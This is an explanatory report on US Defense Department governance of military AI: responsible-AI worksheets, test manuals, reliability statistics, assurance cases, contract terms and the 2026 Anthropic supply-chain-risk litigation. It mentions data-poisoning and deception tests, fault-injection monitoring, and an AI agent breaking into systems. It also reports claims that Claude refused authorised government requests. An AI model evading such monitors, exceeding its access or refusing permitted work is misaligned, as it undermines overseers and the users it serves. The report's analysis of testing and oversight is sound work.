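- plans for retraining and retirement

The web version, CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, lets the team export its answers as a document or a data file. The export would help an accident investigator and the official who decides on the model's security approval (ATO).

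Yet a team can complete the file even if its model performs poorly. It could record that the model misses four failing bearings in ten, describe a remedy, and carry on without applying it. The Toolkit's gates would not prevent this, since they are only "recommended considerations", as Johnson and Hanna put it. The project would be stopped only if the accountable person halted it or if it were refused an approval that some other rule requires.

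### What happened in the pilot projects

The best public evidence on how such tools work comes from *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, a Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) report which covers 11 vendors that tried the worksheets on live prototypes. DIU counted a project as a success if it had identified and documented its problems, even if it had not resolved them. DIU did not report stopping or redesigning any project because of the worksheets, and it did not compare projects before and after using them, or with and without them.

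The worksheets did help DIU get some information from vendors. One company did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets about its algorithm. DIU resolved this concern by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted a description of the company's metrics, not its source code.

Several vendors at first gave answers so brief that DIU could not tell whether the project complied. Most vendors that reached deployment were slow or reluctant to share how they ran and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. The military often had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a deployed system, so it relied on the vendor to monitor itself, and customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. DIU also knew of no audit of any deployed AI system in the defence enterprise, almost three years after DoD had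 committed itself to "auditable" methods.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) noticed that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall. It gave no figures, and well-run companies are probably better at both. The correlation supports DIU's recommendation to ask bidders about responsible AI when choosing between them, but it does not show that filling in worksheets improves a system. One vendor's own account also leaves the benefit unclear. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* said the work showed why developers should weigh the gains from larger language models against possible biases. But it also said the guidelines mirrored many of the principles the company already followed, so they may have changed little there.

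The worksheets took vendors fairly little time. DIU roughly estimated two to six hours for each one, or six to 18 hours over the three stages, although risky projects could take much longer. The demands on the government were heavier. Each project had a DIU programme manager and a technical expert, supported by a team of technical and ethics specialists. DIU considered this expertise integral to the results, so an ordinary programme office has no reason to expect the same results from the worksheets alone.

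### Who has to use the tools

The DIU worksheets and the Toolkit differ most in whether anyone can reject the answers.

| | DIU worksheets | Responsible AI Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged | Vendors whose contracts require the worksheets | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| What they must show | A completed worksheet at each stage | The team's own answers and supporting records |
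| Who can refuse | DIU, by not accepting a worksheet | Nobody under the Toolkit itself |
| Who checks from outside | Nobody routinely, since DIU also runs the project | Nobody routinely |

DIU told companies that the guidelines were not law, but a contract could still require a company to follow them. DIU's acceptance of a completed worksheet usually served as proof of compliance. Some vendors were still confused and sent the worksheets to their lawyers.

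The Toolkit has some force in the senior review of autonomous weapons, where a SHIELD file can help show consistency with the principles. Johnson and Hanna hoped to use Directive 3000.09 as a "pathfinder" for putting the same requirement into other policies. No public rule appears to have made the Toolkit compulsory since then, and CDAO still describes it as a "self-evaluation resource" and a minimum viable product, an early version that its makers plan to improve. An official can refuse the engine model an ATO, but that official's concern is security, so a secure model that is often wrong about bearings could get through.

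There also appears to be no public count of the projects that have used the Toolkit, and without one it is impossible to tell whether its use became routine or was limited to a few enthusiasts. CDAO planned a dashboard to show senior officials the progress and risks of AI projects across the department, but Brooks, in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, still listed it as under development in August 2024. A version of the Toolkit for acquisition staff was also still to come. CDAO had planned to include standard contract language in it, so that each project would not have to draft its own clause on audit access.

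### Should the tools have stayed voluntary?

CDAO had good reasons not to make everyone answer every question. DoD's AI projects vary widely, and according to both sets of slides, existing assessments could overwhelm a small team. Two engineers building an engine model should not have to answer the Toolkit's question about how they tested a swarm of drones. The Toolkit therefore lets teams filter the questions by role, stage and principle. A voluntary tool is also easier to correct. CDAO could rewrite a bad question after a few complaints, whereas DoD took more than ten years to revise Directive 3000.09.

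The better argument is that vendors need to be able to answer honestly. DIU wanted them to be able to disclose weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual consequences, since a company that might lose its contract over an honest answer will probably give a vague one. Any compulsory questionnaire has this problem. Civil aviation deals with it by separating disclosure from certification. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA in confidence, but an airliner still needs a certificate before it carries passengers. DoD could likewise protect what a vendor discloses in a worksheet and still refuse to field a model that fails its tests.

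The main objection to leaving everything voluntary is that only careful teams will use the tools, although careless ones need them more. A team that is late and over budget has a strong incentive to skip an optional assessment. DIU's pilots support this objection. Many vendors withheld information about running their models until the government required them to share it, and monitoring often went unfunded because nobody had to pay for it.

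Voluntary questions are also easy to remove. An earlier version of CDAO's Toolkit told teams to consider harm to society, the environment and civil rights, suggested a procedure for ethical trade-offs, and asked how they would measure consistency with the principles. In the later web version, CDAO removed all three from that part of the assessment. It kept a general instruction to assess the full scope of risks and a question about the principles in programme reviews, and added a question about the ATO. Some of these edits may have made the form easier to use. The Pentagon must notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, but no similar duty appears to cover the Toolkit.

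DoD could have kept most of the questions voluntary and made a few of the answers compulsory. The pilots suggest requiring audit access, money for monitoring, and disclosure of how the vendor updates its model. DIU also asked for a short screening tool to sort projects by risk, so that an engine model would need less scrutiny than a system that helps choose targets. It recommended putting responsible AI work into the initial statement of work, so that vendors could price and plan for it. Once the work is in the contract, the government can also insist that the vendor do it.

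## How are military AI systems tested against the principles?

Testers have to find out whether a vendor's engine model works, even if a contract requires the vendor to monitor it. Their main rule for operational testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026, with no recorded changes.

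The manual binds every part of the department and sets no minimum system size, so it covers the engine model as long as the Air Force buys it through the defence acquisition system. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DoD promised to add both once their test procedures had matured.

### What a programme must plan, measure and report

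DOT&E wrote the manual and decides whether programmes on its oversight list may depart from it. The military services' test agencies run the tests. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, described DOT&E as the Secretary's senior adviser on operational and live-fire testing, with further duties in policy, oversight and reporting. The office lost much of its staff in 2025.

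Every programme needs a test strategy, which for an AI system must include:

- data cards and model cards, as in the Toolkit
- the metrics that testers will use, and how they relate to the mission
- a plan for building and maintaining the test data
- a plan for testing how well people and the system work together
- a list of the measures that testers will repeat after fielding, and a plan for spotting changes that may require new tests
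- evidence that the system is aligned with each of the five principles in its actual mission

The rules on data are the strictest. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on a second and check the finished model on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers then use a fourth set that the developers never see. It must have no examples in common with the other three, resemble real operations and include unfamiliar and faulty inputs. Without this separate set, a developer could tune the model to the test.

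The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as basic metrics. Accuracy is the share of all the model's answers that are correct, precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. The engine model shows why testers need more than one of them. It catches nine of the ten failing bearings and raises about 50 false alerts among 1,000 engines, so its accuracy is about 95% and its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 15%. A model that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy, 99%, but would miss every failing bearing.

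Testers must also evaluate the whole system, including its operators. They measure how quickly it responds, whether users can predict what it will do, and whether users notice when it goes wrong. Live-fire testers, who assess how well a system survives attack, must try to poison its data and deceive it. Testers document anything unexpected and report their results under the general procedures in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and a related manual on software. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs further tests and reports.

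However, the manual sets no pass marks and gives testers no power to stop a system that performs badly. It refers programmes to CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit for details on the principles. This probably comes closer than any other public rule to making the Toolkit compulsory, though it does not require anyone to complete the assessment. The Toolkit may let projects define their own pass marks, so a programme could comply with both documents without having to meet a standard set by anyone else.

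The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, advises government teams on testing AI during design. It imposes no new duties, but it notes that an existing instruction on models and simulations requires programmes to check and approve both an AI model and its data for a specific use. In September the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems.

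CDAO's test frameworks cover four areas: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in operations. CDAO also funds open-source test software through a programme called JATIC, including tools that check datasets for flaws, add realistic blur and noise to images, and simulate attacks on a model. Military AI programmes don't have to use the frameworks or the software, but using them is cheaper than writing their own.

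### Turning each principle into a measure

The measures below follow from the manual and the guidebook, though neither document sets them out in this form.

| Principle | What testers can measure | How well it maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Error rates in stated conditions, and the worst errors a deliberate search can find | Well, once someone has defined the use and the pass mark |
| Governable | The share of planted faults that operators notice, and how quickly they can switch the system off | Well for faults that testers can imagine |
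| Traceable | The share of past outputs that the team can link to a model version and its data | Well for records, badly for understanding |
| Equitable | Differences in error rates between groups | Badly, unless policy settles which groups and differences matter |

Reliability is harder to test in AI than in an aircraft. An aircraft that flies well at 300 knots and at 400 will almost certainly fly well at 350, and engineers know the exceptions, such as speeds close to that of sound, so testers can try a few points and infer the results between them. A machine-learning model may get two similar images right and a third one between them wrong, and usually no theory predicts where this will happen. The Department of Defense therefore advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To measure the average, testers sample typical conditions. For the worst case, they search for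 failures, using each result to choose the next test. This search can show that a dangerous failure exists but not how often it will occur in the field, so testers need both methods.

They also need to know what the developers were trying to achieve. In the guidebook's example, a contractor who earns a bonus if a chemical alarm detects a high share of attacks may deliver one that gives too many false alarms for troops to use.

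To test governability, testers can deliberately cause faults and watch how the system responds. Some designs pair an AI model with a simpler, more dependable backup and a monitor that switches control between them. An uncrewed boat might steer by a learned model until its camera shows something unlike the training images, then switch to a basic collision-avoidance program. The backup makes the boat safer, but it adds to the testing, because testers have to check that the monitor detects the unfamiliar input in time, that the handover does not disturb the steering, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers also have to check whether someone who has watched a screen for six hours still reacts quickly enough.

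Testers can check traceability partly by auditing records. They could pick 50 old alerts and ask the team to identify the model version and training data behind each. But the principle also requires staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, which complete records do not prove. Testers could assess this better by asking operators to predict what the system will do in new cases and counting how often they are right.

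Equity is the hardest of the four to measure. The Department of Defense's principle is to minimise unintended bias, but its manual defines "equitable" as fair and unbiased, without the word "unintended". Read literally, this definition would rule out the deliberate bias towards targeting enemy combatants that the Defense Innovation Board wanted in targeting systems. The guidebook leaves equity out of its list of goals for responsible AI, but includes instructions to look for unwanted bias in the data. It describes this as especially difficult when the data do not record which group a person belongs to.

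To check software that ranks officers for promotion for bias, testers could compare how often it recommends men and women, or how often it overlooks men and women who would have made good commanders. These measures can conflict, and the second depends on information that nobody has, because officers who are passed over never get to show how they would have performed. Even a simple comparison takes a lot of data. If face-recognition software at a base gate recognises 90% of one group and 85% of another, testers need nearly 700 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

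The fifth principle, that staff remain responsible, mostly cannot be tested. The guidebook states that accountability for how a system is used is not a function of testing, though test results help commanders make informed choices.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a specification requires a munition's recognition model to succeed in at least 95% of trials, and the testers will accept the model only if it succeeds in every trial they run. If its true success rate were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power *n*. The testers want that chance to be at most 5%, so that an inadequate model rarely passes. It is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59, so they need 59 trials.

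The general formula is n = ln(1−C)/ln(R), rounded up, where R is the reliability the testers want to show, C is their confidence and ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses 95% confidence.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials a year if repeated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 348 |
| 95% | 59 | 708 |
| 99% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

Confidence here means that a model with a true rate of 95% or less would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

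A model with a true success rate of 99% would still fail the 59-trial test about 45% of the time. Testers who want to allow one failure need 93 trials, and they must decide this before they start. A tester who extends the test only after seeing a failure at trial 40 has made it easier to pass.

For very dangerous tasks, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares machine learning with the strictest level in industrial safety standards, which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Image classifiers and similar models typically fail between once in ten and once in 1,000 demands. Most models would miss the target by a wide margin, and proving that one met it would take almost 30,000 trials without a failure.

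### When the model or the conditions change

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that the trials are independent. These assumptions hold only for one version of the model, in conditions like those of the test. If the Army tested the munition in summer, the 59 successes are evidence only of how it performs in summer. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven, a Pentagon image-recognition programme, identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's accuracy could fall to around 30% in snow.

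Like a change in weather, retraining limits how far earlier test results apply, since the unit no longer uses the version of the model that was tested. The manual therefore requires test plans to state how often developers train the model and how each change relates to earlier tests. The programme decides which changes need a full new test.

A contractor that updates its model every month would need 708 trials a year to show 95% reliability from scratch each time, or 1,416 if the Army wanted separate results for day and night. That many trials would be manageable with recorded images but barely so with live munitions. Frequent testing also gives a poor model more chances to pass by luck. If every monthly version truly worked 95% of the time, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one of the 12 would pass within a year.

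Testers can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images, looking closely at the cases where the two disagree, and concentrating live trials there. This is a form of differential testing, which the manual recommends. But if testers tell developers which images the model got wrong, the developers can train on them, so the hidden set has to keep growing. The Army could also let the contractor retrain monthly but send units a new version only every six months, which would cut the 708 trials to 118. Units would then wait longer for a fix when the enemy changed its camouflage.

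The software changed rapidly while the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period, DARPA announced in April 2024. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to head-on passes within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16, at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights, DARPA reported. DARPA did not reveal which side won.

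These flights showed that an AI pilot could dogfight a crewed aircraft without the safety pilots having to step in, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the software had never changed and all 21 flights had gone perfectly, the team could have claimed only about 87% reliability at 95% confidence. The software kept changing, so the figure for the final version is lower. The dogfights also provide little evidence about whether a pilot would use the off switch in time, because nobody needed it. Testers therefore have to plant faults to check this.

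CDAO's 2022 fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* accepts that testing a system in all operating conditions is impossible and calls for monitoring to continue in the field. Someone then has to decide whether the tests and monitoring are enough to justify using the system despite the remaining gaps.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions behind each step. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects factory workers, where the assumption is that body heat shows through their clothes. For a camera that detects tanks, the assumption might be that the engine is warm.

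Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The team came from CDAO, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their top claim is that the system will work as intended within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in use. For the software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video, a smaller claim might be that it finds 95% of them in open country by day, supported by 59 successful trials. Another might be that analysts notice when the software stops working, supported by the results of tests with planted faults.

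The work has three phases. To prepare for assurance, the developers describe the need, the system and its limits, including how people might misuse it. They write the claims and decide what evidence each requires, who will review it, and how they will maintain assurance later. To establish assurance, they test the system, fix what they find and test again until the reviewers accept the top claim. To maintain assurance, they monitor the system in use, investigate incidents and control which version each unit has. They must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. The plan must also cover retraining, so before the first monthly update arrives, the developers and reviewers should settle which updates need another 59 trials.

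Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews miss dangers that none of them covers. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and both may fail to consider whether a printed patch could fool the robot's camera and cause a collision. A single argument makes this gap easier to see. It can also save time, because developers can use one test report for several reviews.

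The framework does not set a pass mark, prescribe test methods or assign roles. Developers set the criteria by which others will judge their system, unless their organisation imposes some. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes would need more detail to use the framework.

Assurance cases can also give false comfort, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an assurance case for safety, known as a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. An AI assurance case needs a reviewer whose job is to attack the argument, but the framework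 does not require one.

### The test methods ordered in 2026

The gaps in these rules became more important in June 2026, when President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Most of these are generative models, which the operational test manual excludes. The guidebook describes generative AI testing as still in its infancy.

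NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. The president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director would review the methods, and the government would publish them only "where appropriate".

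The test methods that the president ordered had apparently not been published by early December 2026. The agencies may have submitted them on time and kept them classified, as the memorandum allows. On October 20 the NSA (2026) and other agencies released guidance with ten practices to help organisations prepare for and contain incidents during AI training and evaluation, such as an AI agent breaking into a system it has no permission to use. This guidance is not the set of test methods the president ordered.

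The memorandum's definitions suggest what those methods may cover. Reliability means performing without failure under given conditions, which testers can measure much as they do now. Robustness is broader than DoD's principle because it includes performance outside the intended conditions. Controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, resembles governability. Nothing in the list corresponds to equity, although the memorandum separately forbids AI that embeds "ideological bias". Testers would need a definition of that term before they could measure it.

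The White House also asked for a plan, due within 90 days, to expand computing power, which should include an AI test range for national security uses. A shared range could keep test data hidden and run the same trials on every new version of a model, and programmes would not each have to pay for their own range. The range depends on funding from Congress.

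## What do AI contracts with the Pentagon require?

Testing the Air Force's engine model on data its developer has never seen requires a working copy of the model and knowing when the supplier replaces it. DoD's test manual requires the Air Force to plan for this, but only the law and the contract bind the supplier, so the buyer has to turn each principle into a contract term.

### What the buyer has to write down

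The contract for the engine model should begin by stating the model's intended use, since the other terms depend on it. The supplier would agree to provide a data card and a model card, give testers a copy they can run on their own machines, let auditors inspect its records, and warn the Air Force before each retraining. The contract also has to specify who investigates and who pays when the model is wrong about an engine.

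Some of these terms are already standard. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal buying, and DoD adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Both were written with hardware and ordinary software in mind, so the contracting officer, who signs for the government, has to supply the terms they lack. In the table, the rule on interfaces comes from a January 2026 Pentagon memo and the rule on updates from NSPM-11. The others reflect standard FAR terms.

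| Term | What US rules already provide | What the contracting officer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Programme managers must get interface documents good enough for another company to connect to the system | Data cards, model cards and a list of known failures |
| Access for testing | The government may inspect and test what a supplier delivers | Access to training data, or a copy for repeated tests |
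| Audit | On many contracts, auditors may examine costs and prices | Any right to audit the model |
| Updates | Agencies must ensure that suppliers cannot materially change a system without government approval | The notice period, and what counts as material |
| Failure | A commercial product must be fit for the purpose the contract describes, but the supplier usually owes nothing for knock-on damage after acceptance | The purpose, the performance required, and who investigates and pays |

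Two defence buying practices widen the gaps. DoD normally takes commercial software under the supplier's standard licence, unless the licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the department's needs. It also buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which most of the FAR does not cover, so even the standard contract terms are negotiable. A contracting officer who knows little about machine learning may therefore sign a contract the supplier largely wrote.

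### "Any lawful use"

AI suppliers' standard licences usually include a usage policy, a list of things customers may not do with the model. In a January 9 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services. It is unclear whether the department has issued a standard clause.

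Under such a term, a supplier can no longer treat a lawful military use as a breach of contract. The term does not by itself oblige the supplier to retrain a model that refuses certain requests, so a contract could remove the usage policy's limits on the customer while the model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse.

A limit to "lawful" use may also allow uses that violate the department's own policy. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so a unit that put a model into an autonomous weapon that had skipped the senior review would violate the directive but might not break any statute or treaty. If it broke none, the supplier would have no grounds for complaint under the contract. The department's own lawyers would normally be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has no basis for disputing their judgment.

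The term also fits badly with DoD's principle of reliability, which calls for explicit, well-defined uses. A tester cannot test a model for everything the law allows, and the FAR's promise of fitness for purpose means little if the purpose is anything lawful. DoD can keep the contract broad and have each project define a narrower use to test, but the January memo does not require that.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

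Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to accept the term for two uses. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 CDAO signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's usage policy for DoD always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

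Most of what is publicly known about the negotiations comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, DoD asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions for a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. Anthropic dropped most but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

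On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave DoD and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence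 contracts.

Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, wanted a say in operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press. But on the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic won the California case in August but lost the Washington case in September, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department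 of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose a risk under that law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
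| Was the process fair? | No | Yes |

The different definitions explain part of the split. The D.C. Circuit held, two to one, that FASCSA does not require bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully control, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that on the majority's reading a supplier could become a security risk merely by enforcing an open contract term.

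The ruling may be narrower than that, because Katsas also relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which he found had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. A supplier whose limits were only written terms could argue that its case was different.

The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. To change Claude, the company must supply a new model, which DoD and outside cloud providers test before anyone may use it. She noted that one well-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked to fix it. Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic might build into Claude's design, and wrote that DoD "reasonably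 feared" the company would block functions that the department considered authorised.

These findings are compatible, because the California evidence weighs strongly against a remote switch-off during an operation but does not rule out an unwelcome restriction in the next version. Testing each version before use is the obvious protection against such a restriction. Hegseth's January memo leaves less time for this testing, because it makes the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release a primary purchasing criterion.

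For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin had found that Hegseth exceeded his legal powers with a much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. If the government issues a formal exclusion order under FASCSA, contractors that find a banned product in their work will have three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). They can request waivers for individual programmes.

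On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

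### Who should set the limits?

The government says the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military use. Congress writes the laws, voters choose the president, and officers answer to both, whereas a company's executives answer to its owners. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. There is also a practical argument that a commander relying on a model during an operation cannot stop to ask whether a planned use fits a supplier's definition of autonomous warfare. If five suppliers each write their own definition, staff will have to remember which model they may use for what.

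In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military a product it depends on and then reserving control over the product's lawful uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, and he filed a brief supporting the administration in the D.C. Circuit.

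Two incidents supported this concern, though the two sides disagree about what they show. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him DoD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, this would have been unworkable in combat. He also said an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software company, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit majority thought this left DoD unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told DoD before the designation that the company had no objection.

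Anthropic holds that a supplier may decline uses it judges its model unfit for. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

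The limit on weapons is easier to defend as a technical judgment. Aircraft manufacturers publish the speeds and loads their aircraft can withstand, and nobody regards this as a veto over air operations. But an air force can exceed those limits in an emergency and accept the consequences, which is roughly what DoD wanted to be able to do with Claude. The comparison suggests that a warning could meet much of Anthropic's concern about reliability, if users had to take responsibility for ignoring it.

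It would not address the concern about surveillance, which is mainly about what a government ought to do and would remain even if Claude worked perfectly. The government can fairly answer that Congress should fix a gap in the law. Anthropic can answer that Congress has not done so, and that a company need not help in the meantime. Neither answer explains why refusing to sell should have any consequence worse than losing the sale. Lin wrote that DoD is free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority went further because Claude was also inside contractors' systems, and DoD could not remove it from them just by ending its own contract.

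### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that DoD had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The press reported in February 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and published some of the wording.

OpenAI says that DoD may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. Google followed in April with an agreement that, according to the technology news site The Information, states that the models are not intended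 for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

The main difference is who defines the limit on weapons. Anthropic wanted to bar the use outright. OpenAI's wording bars only what government rules already restrict, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to the directive would not loosen the contract. If a court agreed, this would be valuable protection, since President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the OpenAI arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, and outsiders cannot check either company's account without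 the full contract.

### Control, objectivity and security

In June 2026, NSPM-11 turned some of the Pentagon's complaints into policy for every national security agency. The White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

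Part of this protects testing, because the Air Force can repeat its tests if the engine supplier must get approval before replacing the model. But the policy is about what a supplier is able to do, and a company that hosts a model on its own servers can always turn it off, even if that breaches the contract. Running the model on government-controlled servers is a better safeguard. OpenAI's filters may also be hard to reconcile with the policy if they can block a military user's request.

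The standard terms of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) already give the government some protection, because they require a contractor to keep working during a contract dispute. They do not protect the government where the FAR does not apply, or where the model's supplier sells through another company and has no contract with the government.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. An agency can terminate for convenience and pay for work already done, or terminate for default, in which case the supplier may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. The White House did not define a pattern, so a supplier cannot tell whether two refusals in a negotiation would count. Agency heads may allow exceptions of up to a year each.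 They must report these within 30 days to two of the president's advisers, but NSPM-11 does not require them to tell Congress.

Hegseth's January memo added a criterion of "model objectivity". He wanted to exclude models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and gave CDAO 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks. It is unclear whether CDAO did so. Benchmarks are straightforward for questions with known answers, such as the range of a missile. For disputed questions, testers could swap the political parties in otherwise identical prompts and check whether the model treats them alike. This would show whether the model is consistent, but not whether its answers are true. A supplier could also reasonably suspect that the choice of questions was political.

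Even a good benchmark would affect only who wins the contract. To keep the model objective after an update, the contracting officer would have to write the benchmark into the contract and repeat the test.

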